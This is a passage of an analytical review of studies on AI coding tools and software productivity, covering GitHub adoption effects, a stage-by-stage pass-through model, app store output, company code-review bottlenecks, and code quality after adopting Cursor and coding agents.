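Developers might still have adopted the AI tools just before a busy spell, so the researchers repeated the analysis on two products that contain no AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages software so that it runs the same way on every machine, and the researchers detected its adoption as they did Claude Code's, from the first commit to a particular file. Adopters of both products had a burst of activity that mostly faded within about five weeks. After 21 to 30 weeks, commits were an estimated 14% higher for GitHub Pro adopters, which could be due to chance, and 23% higher for Docker adopters. Even if Docker's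 whole 23% came from developers being busy, interactive agents would still have raised commits by about 86%.

This test is less reassuring for later stages of the process. Docker adopters issued 12% more releases, compared with 20% for interactive agents and 10% for code completion. They also opened 22% more pull requests, twice the gain from code completion. Docker probably does help people ship software, so part of its effect should be real. But the true effect of interactive agents on releases could be well below 20%, and the small effects of code completion on pull requests and releases are hard to distinguish from the effect of simply being busy.

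The researchers judged their result for code completion consistent with the field experiments by Cui and colleagues, but the estimates for individual outcomes match less closely. The field experiments found a 26% increase in pull requests, compared with 11% on GitHub, though the margin of error in the field experiments is wide enough to include 11%.

For commits, the increase was instead larger on GitHub than in field experiments. An early draft of *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) put the experimental increase at about 13.6%, and the GitHub increase was 36%. Subtracting Docker's 23% from the 36% leaves 13%, close to the experimental figure. That may be a coincidence, since the Docker data come from 2025 and the code-completion data from 2022, but it fits the idea that busy spells inflate the GitHub estimates somewhat.

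Agents tend to write wordier code than people do, and Demirer and colleagues accept that this may inflate the figures for lines and files. It would not explain the rise in commits or pull requests. Developers could have raised those counts by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, but the average number of lines per commit did not fall, which is evidence against that.

The measure of releases is coarse, though, and may hide some of the gain. For each week, it counts how many of the projects a developer had worked on during the previous twelve weeks issued at least one release. A project that issues three releases in a week therefore counts once. The measure also ignores the size of a release, so a team that ships every month and now puts twice as much into each version would show no gain. It covers a minority of developers, because those with no releases before adoption have no baseline.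 Only 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters had one.

### Why the gain shrinks on the way to a release

Demirer says in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a whole day. They may well be right about particular tasks. He attributes the small rise in releases to the fact that each stage of the work needs both output from the stage below and human effort, and AI has increased the supply of that output much more than the supply of human effort.

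For the new checkout page, agents may write the code for ten versions in a morning, but an engineer still has to read the code, somebody has to decide which version fits the rest of the shop, and the team has to test that version before customers see it. If those people have no more hours than before, most of the extra code is never released.

The researchers' model has six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Above the lowest stage, the output of stage s is

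y(s) = [α·y(s−1)^ρ + (1 − α)·e(s)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where y(s−1) is the output of the stage below, e(s) is the effort that goes into stage s, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two. The exponent ρ depends on how well one input can replace the other, as explained below.

AI can enter e(s) in two ways. It can make a person's own effort go further, as code completion does for typing, or it can produce output that a person has to check, in which case only the checked output counts. If an agent prepares 20 pull requests in a day and an engineer has three hours to review them at two an hour, only six count.

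Now suppose that AI multiplies the output of the stage below by A, while human effort at this stage stays the same. The output of this stage is then multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

This is the pass-through, the part of the gain that survives one step up. The symbols mean the following:

- A is the factor by which output rises at the stage below, so A = 2 is a doubling.
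- θ (theta) measures how strongly this stage depends on the one below. With θ = 0.5, a 1% increase below produces an increase of about 0.5% here.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more input from below can replace human effort. Near 0, the two have to come in fixed proportions, and extra code is useless without extra review. Above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for missing review.
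- ρ (rho) is σ rewritten in the form that the formula needs. It is negative whenever σ is below 1.

The researchers estimate σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ = (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. To see what this means, take θ = 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, and double the output of the lower stage:

[0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21.

Doubling the number of commits, for example, would raise pull requests by only 21%. If commits grew without limit, the first term would vanish and the result would be 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26, an increase of 26%. Pull requests would rise no further because someone still has to turn the commits into a coherent proposal.

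The next stage starts from 1.21 instead of 2, and the same formula gives about 1.09, so after two stages a 100% gain has shrunk to about 9%.

The researchers made their own estimate of σ and θ from the code-completion data, because code completion helps only with writing lines. They took the 228% increase in lines as given and searched for the values that best reproduced the gains at the five stages above. The best fit was θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25. At those values, doubling the output of one stage raises output at the next by 43%, and unlimited output would raise it by 59%. The table compares the formula's predictions, using these rounded values, with the researchers' measurements.

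| Stage | Code completion, predicted | Code completion, measured | Interactive agents, predicted | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +54% | +51% | +58% | +187% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% | +20% | +65% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The model fits code completion well, but Demirer and colleagues chose its two adjustable numbers to match these same five gains, so a good fit was likely. They call the model highly stylised and do not claim that it shows how software is really made.

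Interactive agents more than tripled the gain in lines of code, yet the predicted gain in releases stays at about 9%. By these numbers, code completion had already delivered nearly all the gain in releases that faster typing could, and unlimited free code would raise releases by less than 10%.

The gains from interactive agents are much larger than predicted, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents help directly at later stages, for instance by editing several files at once or summarising changes for a reviewer. The same explanation fits autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, and their gains exceed the prediction by the most at that stage.

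In this model, a tool's effect on releases therefore depends heavily on where it enters the process. With the fitted values, doubling lines of code raises releases by about 8%, while doubling pull requests raises them by about 25%, because the gain passes through fewer stages. A tool that modestly improves reviewing or deciding could do more for the finished product than one that greatly speeds up writing code.

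The formula holds human effort fixed at every stage, but in practice people shift their time between stages. An engineer who saves five hours on writing code can spend them on reviewing, and then the total gain is larger than the formula predicts. The researchers made the assumption because the problem has no neat solution when people can rearrange their time. This rearranging may explain some of the gap between the predicted and measured gains for interactive agents, but the data cannot show how much.

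Demirer and colleagues suggest that the model also applies to creative and design work, including the first idea for a feature. AI can propose any number of features, but a person, often the product manager, has to judge which one is worth building. The model predicts that if her effort and her team's attention stay the same, many more AI-written proposals would add little to what the team ships.

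### New apps, and whether anyone used them

The gains also show up in GitHub's public totals. Merged pull requests and new projects grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then visibly sped up in early 2025. Pull requests sped up more than new projects, as expected from the model. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed more than 5% of all public commits. Its real share was probably higher, because developers often commit its work under their own names.

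A release on GitHub may reach nobody, so the researchers also collected monthly records from four marketplaces through May 2026. They excluded apps owned by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung because these often come preinstalled.

| Marketplace | New apps per month before agents | New apps per month in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
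| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |
| SourceForge (mostly desktop software) | No change in trend | No change in trend |

The timing suggests that AI contributed to the increases, but it doesn't show that AI caused every one. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents were common. The researchers think code completion may have been enough for such small programs.

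They then added up how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. They counted downloads on Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, and user ratings on the App Store because Apple does not publish downloads. The totals for the App Store and Google Play were about the same in 2024 and 2025, although the App Store had many more new apps by the end of that time. The total for Chrome extensions fell, as it had before agents arrived.

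A larger share of new apps also found almost no audience. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%, and the increase on Google Play was smaller.

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations and say their data cannot distinguish between them. The additional apps may be worse, because AI has made it easy to publish something that barely works, while testing it, polishing it and adapting it to what customers want still takes people's time. Or the apps may be as good as before, but people have no more attention to give them. Search results and recommendations have limited space, and users don't have more time to try apps just because more exist.

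If quality is the problem, better tools or more careful work after the first version could turn the additional apps into additional use. If limited attention is the problem, building faster will not help, and a team would do better to spend its time choosing what to build and getting it noticed.

The researchers also argue that the new apps have not benefited users by serving small audiences well, because total use would then have risen, or at least more apps would have passed the low thresholds. This seems too strong. A parent who builds an app for one school's bus timetable may have forty grateful users and three ratings. By the researchers' measure that app counts as a failure, and a thousand apps like it would hardly raise total use. They concede that ratings and downloads are imperfect measures of an app's value, especially when it is free, and that barely a year of data on apps from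 the agent era may be too little for slow successes to appear.

Later figures show a similar pattern. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that the App Store gained about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026 alone (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). The 2026 figure is about 93,000 a month, close to the researchers' own count. New releases doubled in that half-year while downloads grew by 2% (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*).

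### What the data leave out

The study misses the software that companies build for their own staff and most of what they sell to other companies. A bank's payment system or a retailer's stock-control program does not appear in app stores, and its code is usually private. The gains could be larger or smaller for such software. Companies tend to have more rules about review and testing, which would reduce the gains, but their internal tools do not have to compete for attention.

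Demirer and colleagues checked one part of this gap with GitHub's internal data from November 2025. Their method had found only 24% of the people who used autonomous agents that month, because the rest worked only in private projects. Among the people it found, 73% of agent use was in public projects. The estimates may therefore describe public developers well but provide little information about the larger group that works in private.

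The study also measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, which cannot show whether the code will be easy to maintain or contains security flaws. The researchers warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so the numbers may not carry over to other kinds of work.

### A smaller estimate from Python code

Another large study of GitHub found much smaller gains. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in the version of their paper published in *Science*, measured how much code AI had written rather than who had adopted a tool. They collected more than 30 million Python commits made by about 160,000 developers in six countries from the start of 2019 to the end of 2024. The data therefore cover code completion and chatbots but end just before interactive agents spread.

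The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code using functions, which are short, self-contained blocks of a program. The human-written examples came mainly from 2018, before capable coding models existed. To produce the AI-written examples, the researchers had one language model describe each human function in plain English and a second model write a new function from the description. The two functions in each pair therefore did the same job and differed mainly in whether a human or a model wrote them. Given one AI-written and one human-written function, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

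By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions by developers in the United States, up from about 5% in 2022, according to *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, which led the work. The share was 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China.

Daniotti and colleagues then compared each American developer's activity across quarters, controlling for trends that affected everyone. An increase in the share of AI-written code from zero to 29% was associated with a 3.6% increase in commits. That is a tenth of the 36% increase that Demirer and colleagues found for people who adopted code completion.

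Classifier errors are probably part of the reason. If the classifier mistakes some human code for AI code, some quarters that appear to have a lot of AI code are actually ordinary, which shrinks the measured difference between the two kinds of quarter. When the researchers corrected for this, their estimates rose substantially. The estimate also depends on other choices, since the 2025 draft of the paper gave 2.4% for nearly the same share of AI code.

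The two studies also looked at different people. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who were keen enough to pay for Copilot in its first months and were active in the week they subscribed, which probably pushes their figure up. The true average for code completion is likely between 3.6% and 36%, and the 13.6% from the field experiments is within that range.

The studies differ more seriously on who benefits. In the Python study the whole gain went to experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Newcomers used AI for more of their code (37%, compared with 27% among the most experienced) but showed no significant gain. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. But in the study by Demirer and colleagues the least active developers gained most, and in the company experiments junior staff seemed to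 gain most.

The studies may conflict partly because they classify developers differently. A senior engineer who rarely posts public code counts as inactive in one and as experienced in the other. Percentage gains also look larger for people who start from almost nothing. Neither point explains why newcomers in the Python study showed no clear gain, which remains an open question.

Daniotti and colleagues value the 3.6% increase in commits at $23 billion to $38 billion a year in the United States, based on the wages employers pay for coding. This estimate assumes that an additional commit is worth as much as an average one. In the GitHub study, code completion raised releases by less than a third as much as it raised commits. If the same holds for the Python developers, their output of finished software rose by closer to 1%, and much of the estimated value had not yet reached anyone outside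 the team.

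## What changed inside 718 companies that adopted coding tools

The GitHub studies measured individual developers, but a company can gain less than its developers do individually, because colleagues have to spend time reviewing each extra pull request. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) measured whole companies, including their private code. After adopting coding agents, companies produced about 30% more code but finished about the same number of tasks. Code review seems to account for much of the gap.

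### How the comparison works

The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The paper's August 4, 2026 version covers about 300 million work events by 700,000 workers at 718 companies, from January 2021 to March 2026. An event might be a commit, a meeting in Google Calendar, or a task closed in Jira, a widely used task-tracking program. Jellyfish also has staff records and usage logs for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers could therefore follow a feature like the checkout page from the first task to the finished product, and see whether the company had adopted an AI tool by then.

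Jellyfish did not fund the study, and it reviewed the manuscript only to check for confidential information. But all the companies in the data are Jellyfish customers, and companies that pay to measure their engineers' work may be better organised than most.

Companies adopted the tools at different times, so those that had not yet adopted them can serve as a comparison group for those that had. Suppose company A gives its engineers an agent in April 2025, company B does so in October, and company C still has none the following March. Between April and October, the changes at B and C indicate roughly what would have happened at A without the agent. After October, only C can serve as a comparison for A and B. A staggered difference-in-differences design combines many such comparisons.

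The method works only if early adopters, late adopters and non-adopters would have changed in similar ways without the tools, though they can differ in size and productivity. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a company takes to gather information, get security and legal approval, and run a pilot, and that these delays probably have little to do with how fast the company is growing.

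That is plausible for a gap of a few months between two similar companies. It is less plausible for a company that raises money, hires forty engineers and buys agents in the same quarter, because the new engineers would make the agents look productive. Private use of AI at company C would instead make the measured effect too small.

### More code, few more finished tasks

Chen and Stratton distinguish assistants from agents. Their assistant category roughly matches code completion but also includes chat. Adopting assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the effect on commits was statistically significant. Adopting agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were significant.

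The rise in pull requests is about a third of the 65% increase that Demirer and colleagues found for interactive agents on GitHub. Chen and Stratton note that they treat a whole company as an adopter from a single date, so engineers who don't use the tool lower the average. Less active developers, who had the largest percentage gains, also raise the GitHub average.

The researchers measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues and epics. An issue is a task that a team resolves once its code is running in the live product, and an epic is a whole project or feature made up of many issues. Both counts rose slightly after companies adopted assistants or agents, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Companies that adopted agents were probably finishing at most 12% more tasks, even though they were writing 30% more code.

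Tasks, like pull requests, vary in size, so counting them has the same weakness. If agents led a team to put the new card form and the new address form into one issue instead of two, the team would do the same work and the count would halve. Chen and Stratton therefore used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and found no sign that the average prediction rose after adoption.

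This check makes it unlikely that bigger tasks hid a large gain, but it can't detect every kind of extra work. An engineer might use the time she saves to test the checkout page on more phones, which leaves the Jira issue looking the same, or to build a small tool that nobody records in Jira.

A commercial data set gives a similar figure for individuals. Osmani reports in *Agentic Code Review* that the code-analytics company GitClear found daily AI users produced about four times as much as non-users in 2025, but only about 12% more than they had produced a year earlier. GitClear's Bill Harding says even part of that 12% arises because stronger developers are more likely to use AI every day.

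### Longer reviews and more corrections

The paper attributes the lost gain from agents to code review, which took longer and led to more requests for revisions. According to an Ars Technica report reproduced at length in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose 49%, comments per pull request rose 35%, and the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI, gives that last increase as 12 percentage points, from 13%.

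Pull requests rose by 23% and comments per pull request by 35%, so the total number of comments rose by about 66% (1.23 × 1.35 = 1.66), while the share of workers who review code rose by only 14%.

The rise in comments is the weakest of these signs that human reviewers had more to do, because AI reviewers wrote 23.3% of all review comments by March 2026. If the 35% rise includes AI comments, and there were none before, then people wrote only about 4% more comments per pull request (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.035). The longer review times and extra requests for changes are better evidence.

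Jellyfish's own analysis, *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* (2026), reports that across more than 700 companies, cycle times fell between November 2025 and January 2026 while the number of pull requests grew. This seems to contradict the longer review times, but cycle time usually includes writing the code, so it can fall while review takes longer. The figures also describe a thirteen-week trend, with no comparison group to show what AI contributed.

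### The November version

Chen and Stratton updated the paper on November 14, 2026, and the new results are more favourable to agents. The table compares the estimated effects of agents in the two versions. Its estimates for the newer version come from Woodruff's account in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
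| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished Jira issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Time in review | +49% (submission to merge) | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The increase in finished issues now exceeds 12%, the upper limit in the August version. The new data include five more months, so better agents and more practice with them could explain this. But the set of companies also changed, as it had before. A preliminary version that Jellyfish described covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. The October headlines that agents produce more code but no more software now look too pessimistic.

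The gain in finished tasks is still less than half the gain in pull requests. In the November figures, the gain in finished issues was 13.7%, about 38% of the 35.7% gain in pull requests. On GitHub, the gain in releases from interactive agents was about 31% of the gain in pull requests. The similar pattern is more convincing because the two studies used different data and measured output differently.

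### Why review slowed down

The number of pull requests alone could have caused much of the delay. When work arrives at random times, a small increase can cause a long queue if the reviewer is already busy. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrival and review times, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

W = 1 / (c − a),

where c is the number of pull requests she can review in a week and a is the number that arrive. If she can review 10 and receives 7, the average is a third of a week. If arrivals rise by 23%, to 8.6, it becomes 1/1.4, or about 0.7 of a week. The time more than doubles, although the code is no worse and she works at the same speed.

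Reviewers also spent longer on each pull request once they started, which a longer queue cannot explain. In the November version, the wait for a reviewer rose 59.9% and active review time rose 58.5%. Both increases are larger than the 56.1% rise in the total, so either the total includes some other period or the researchers calculated the figures separately. Pipeline Mag reported that pull requests did not get bigger in the August data, so the longer reviews suggest that each change needed more checking or correction. The researchers' model includes the possibility that AI lowers the quality of the code that reaches reviewers.

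Companies may also have become stricter about reviewing code. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said that AI-written commits had caused outages at their company, which then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Such a rule would lengthen reviews even if the code did not get worse on average. This is one account from 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common these rules are.

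In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew that part of the code. So if only two people understand the shop's payment code, hiring ten more engineers will not speed up reviews of the checkout page for some months.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) quotes an explanation from Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit. He says product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive, but now review is the only filter left. Gill offers no data, and his company sells a review product. Still, if a product manager turns down a weak idea before an agent builds it, nobody has to review the code.

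### Employment

Chen and Stratton measured each company's total employment by the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, and its engineering employment by the number of active workers on Jellyfish. They found no significant change in either that they could attribute to AI. Their estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and 13.8% in the number of engineers.

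The second limit is too loose to be reassuring. The study cannot rule out that a company with 200 engineers lost 27 of them to AI. If 12% of engineers normally leave each year, a company that stopped hiring for a year would shrink by a smaller proportion than that.

The tighter limit on total employment doesn't help much either. Where one employee in five is an engineer, losing 13.8% of the engineers reduces total staff by only 2.8%. Totals can also hide a change in who holds the jobs, such as fewer juniors and more seniors, which payroll records by age can show better. Because agents spread only from early 2025, the August data cover little more than a year in which companies could have changed their hiring.

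Engineers' work changed more clearly than their headcount. In the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell 22.7% and labour spent on review rose 43.4%.

### Uneven use and newer agents

The estimates are averages across all of a company's engineers, including those who never use the tool. Briefly's *'A rocket ship.' AI is doubling software output* reports that median adoption of AI tools was 63% in Jellyfish's benchmark of more than 700 companies. If 63% of engineers used agents and the rest were unaffected, the 30% rise in code would be about 48% for each user. The upper limit on the increase in finished tasks would rise in the same proportion, from 12% to about 19%. Uneven use can therefore explain why the gains look small, but not why finished work rose so much less than code.

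In the same benchmark, engineers at companies with the highest adoption merged 2.2 pull requests a week, compared with 1.12 at companies with low adoption. The high-adoption companies may differ in other ways, such as being younger or having less old code to maintain. The comparison also doesn't measure how many features were finished.

The age of the data matters more. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for OpenAI, report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same months, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The August version of Chen and Stratton's paper covers little of this growth, and even the November version's data end before the release of the autumn 2026 models.

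In the November version, Chen and Stratton also use their model to project how much companies' software output will grow by 2031. If review improves only at its current pace, output rises 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises 341.4%. These are five-year projections from a short record, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but the gap between them shows how much depends on whether AI can take over some of the reviewing.

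### Can AI do the reviewing?

AI has so far taken over little of the code review at these companies. About 80% of them had used AI code review by March 2026, but it appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. AI wrote 23.3% of all comments, so it left about twice as many on each pull request it reviewed as the average pull request received in total. Some of those comments will catch real mistakes, but someone also has to read them.

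Other counts are higher. According to GitHub figures reported by Osmani, an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the platform, and GitHub's own Copilot reviewer has completed more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year. Among companies that used agents for review, Jellyfish reports that agents appeared on 22% of reviews at the average company in mid-2025. These figures cover different groups, so they cannot show how fast AI review is spreading inside companies.

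The most detailed evidence that AI code review helps comes from Jellyfish's own engineers. Jellyfish reports that developers who adopted Bugbot, an AI reviewer, more than doubled the number of pull requests they completed, and that reviewers requested 39% fewer changes from them. Nine months later they were still completing about twice as many. But their median pull request took 17.8 hours to complete, compared with 5.5 hours for other developers. Jellyfish thinks this is because twice as many pull requests were waiting for human reviewers.

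If that is right, the AI reviewer improved the code before a person looked at it, but developers still had to wait for that person. Developers also chose whether to use Bugbot, and the most productive may have been the most willing. Jellyfish argues that the difference is too large and has lasted too long to come only from self-selection, but it doesn't say how much might come from coding agents that the same people could have started using at the time.

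Engineers elsewhere still report problems with review. In a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, Kerner reports. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in that answer. But half of the respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25%, close to what Chen and Stratton measured.

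In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. This saves time, but an agent that misunderstood a request for a checkout page may make the same mistake when it reviews the page. Only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

AI review probably saves the most time where a company lets it approve changes without a person. *Code review bottlenecks*, by the software company Assembled, describes how hard it is to set the rules for automatic approval. If they are too loose, engineers send work through the AI reviewer because its checks are lax, and bugs build up in the main code. If they are too strict, engineers try it twice, get rejected and stop using it, so it saves no time.

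Woodruff points out that loose rules and better tools both shorten the time to approval. A manager who watches only that number may not learn for months which of them caused the improvement.

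## Code quality, and how well developers understand AI-written code

A change that gets through review too easily may cause no trouble until someone has to alter that code months later. To look for these delayed problems, researchers have tracked open-source projects for some months after they adopted AI tools. Most of these studies found that the code became more complex, though one large study found no broad decline in quality. In an experiment with students, those who let an agent write their code understood it much less well.

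### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by He, Miller and colleagues, follows 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each project's adoption by its first commit to Cursor's instruction files, as Demirer and colleagues did for Claude Code. They kept only projects that at least ten GitHub users had bookmarked, which excludes most homework and toy programs.

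The researchers estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age and its activity in each of the previous six months. They matched each adopter with up to three projects in the same programming language that were similarly likely to adopt Cursor but never did. The monthly history matters because two projects with 20 pull requests in July are a poor match if one is growing and the other is declining. The matching produced 1,380 comparison projects, which the researchers compared with the adopters using a difference-in-differences design and data up to August 2025.

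Adopters produced code much faster in the first month, adding three to five times as many lines as expected and making 55% more commits. Neither gain was detectable by the third month. Over the whole period after adoption, they added 29% more lines on average, while the 3% rise in commits could easily be due to chance.

The researchers measured quality with SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it. It warns of likely bugs, security weaknesses and code that will be hard to maintain, though some warnings are false alarms. It also calculates cognitive complexity, a score that rises with every condition, loop and level of nesting. A checkout function that checks the basket, the country and the card scores higher if those checks are nested inside one another than if they run one after another. After adoption, warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 42%, and both stayed high after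 the gain in speed had disappeared.

A bigger program usually has more warnings and more complexity, so those increases do not show that Cursor's code was that much worse. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the size of the code, He and colleagues found no effect of Cursor on warnings and a 9% increase in complexity. Most of the extra burden therefore seems to come from the amount of code, though maintainers have to deal with it either way.

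More complex code also slows later work, but probably not enough to explain why the gain vanished. In the researchers' model, lines added in the following month change in proportion to complexity raised to the power −0.72. A 42% rise in complexity then gives

1.42^(−0.72) ≈ 0.78,

or about 22% fewer lines. By their calculation, complexity would have had to increase by roughly 300% to cancel the benefit of Cursor. They suspect that many developers tried the tool on tasks that suited it, grew frustrated with harder ones and stopped using it. Projects did keep a gain in months when someone was still editing the Cursor files, which fits this account, although people may also edit those files mainly when they are busy.

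### Projects that began with agents

During that study, Cursor was changing from an editor with chat to one with an interactive agent. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), Agarwal, He and Vasilescu repeated the analysis for agents that open their own pull requests, such as Codex and Claude Code. They dated each project's adoption from its first pull request by an agent, which for most projects came in spring or summer 2025.

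They also separated 401 projects with no trace of an AI editor from 117 that had used one, such as Cursor, before adopting their first agent. The table compares the average effects in both groups with those for the Cursor adopters. Asterisks mark estimates that could easily be due to chance.

| | Adopted Cursor | Began with agents | Used AI editors, then agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting projects | 806 | 401 | 117 |
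| Comparison projects | 1,380 | 606 | 73 |
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Projects that adopted agents without having used AI editors first added about three times as many lines as expected in the month of adoption, and 49% to 109% more than expected over the next six months. Where developers had already used AI editors, commits were 16% to 28% above the expected level for about three months, then fell below it.

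Projects that already used AI editors were far more established than the others, with a median of 740 pull requests compared with 122, so their maintainers may have been more careful about merging an agent's work. This makes it hard to conclude that a project's first AI tool brings most of the speed and the next adds little. Projects with no trace of AI may also have used it, because a developer who pastes code from a chatbot leaves no file behind.

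Complexity rose in both groups. But in the projects that had used AI editors, it was already significantly higher than in the comparison projects two months before the first agent pull request, so agents cannot have caused that part of the difference. The earlier AI editors may have caused it, or the 73 comparison projects may have been poor matches. The estimate for projects that began with agents is more believable because it rests on more data.

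### A study that found no broad decline

Fang, Zhang and colleagues reached a more reassuring result in *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026). They looked for open-source projects whose developers had saved their conversations with Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code alongside the code. To study quality, they took 608 projects that were already on GitHub before their first saved conversation and compared each one before and after that date.

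The share of commits that touched tests rose only slightly, from 5.2% to 6.0%. Automated checks, which run whenever someone changes the code, failed 29.1% of the time before and 27.4% after. The number of issues labelled as bugs also stayed about the same. Bug fixes rose from 9.6% to 16.9% of commits, but the researchers attribute this to a fall in other commits, because the average number of bug fixes per project dropped slightly.

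One result was clearly worse, as the average time to resolve an issue rose from 10.5 days to 29.4. Fang and colleagues claim only that these changes are associated with AI adoption.

Their study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from what happens to any young project. Nine in ten projects dated from 2025 or later, and the average one had fewer than two active contributors. New projects often start with a burst of coding and then settle into occasional fixes, with or without AI. The researchers adjusted for each project's age and earlier trend, but a project only a few months old has little earlier trend to measure. They found broadly similar quality results in 114 older projects with about five contributors each, so the projects' youth probably doesn't fully explain the results.

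The kind of project affects the measures too. People report bugs in software they use, so a program that someone wrote only for personal use may have many bugs and no reports. At least half of these projects had no issue labelled as a bug in either period, so a decline would be hard to detect.

The studies also measured different things. Complexity and warnings describe how the code is written, while tests and automated checks show whether it currently works. A new checkout page could pass every test and still mix its price, tax and delivery rules so much that adding a second currency takes a week instead of a day. So AI may have made code harder to change without making it fail more often in the first months. The studies with comparison projects are stronger evidence that the tools caused a change, but their measures are signs of future trouble, and none of the three counted faults that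 reached users.

The saved conversations may also help explain why the early gain from Cursor faded. The share of commits that included these conversations fell from 33% in the first month to 16% after six months and 4% after twelve. Developers may have stopped using AI, as He and colleagues suspected, or they may only have stopped saving the conversations.

### Written instructions for agents

Average effects don't show the large differences between teams, which may come partly from what they tell their agents. A project can include files that explain how its code is organised, which rules to follow and how to run the tests. In the online shop's file, the team might tell agents to use the existing price calculator and never write a new one.

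In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the projects in the agent study by whether they contained such files. Among projects that began with agents, complexity rose 53% in those without written instructions and 27% in those with them. Warnings rose 24% without instructions and 14% with them. Agents sped up both kinds of project, with commits rising 38% without instructions and 28% with them.

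There are several reasons to doubt that the instructions caused this difference. Teams that write them may also review more carefully, test more or pay for better models. The timing also weakens the case for causation, because only 3.8% of the projects that began with agents and had instructions had committed their first instruction file before the month they adopted the agent. The paper notes, however, that some teams may have written instructions because quality was already slipping, in which case the true benefit would be larger than measured.

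The gap could also be chance. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, the effect on complexity was 0.423 without instructions (standard error 0.118) and 0.236 with them (standard error 0.077). If the two estimates were independent, their difference would be 0.187 with a standard error of

√(0.118² + 0.077²) ≈ 0.14,

which is about 1.3 standard errors from zero. The calculation is rough, because both groups share the same comparison projects, but the evidence for a real gap is weaker than "53% against 27%" suggests.

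Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call their results hypothesis-generating but still advise teams to write the instructions. That seems reasonable, since a few pages take little time to write and the advice does no obvious harm if it turns out to be wrong. Two thirds of the 441 private company projects they examined had no such instructions, and developers never edited 74% of the AI configuration files after committing them. Even with instructions, complexity rose by a quarter, so teams would still need to spend time simplifying their code.

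### Delivery speed and failed releases

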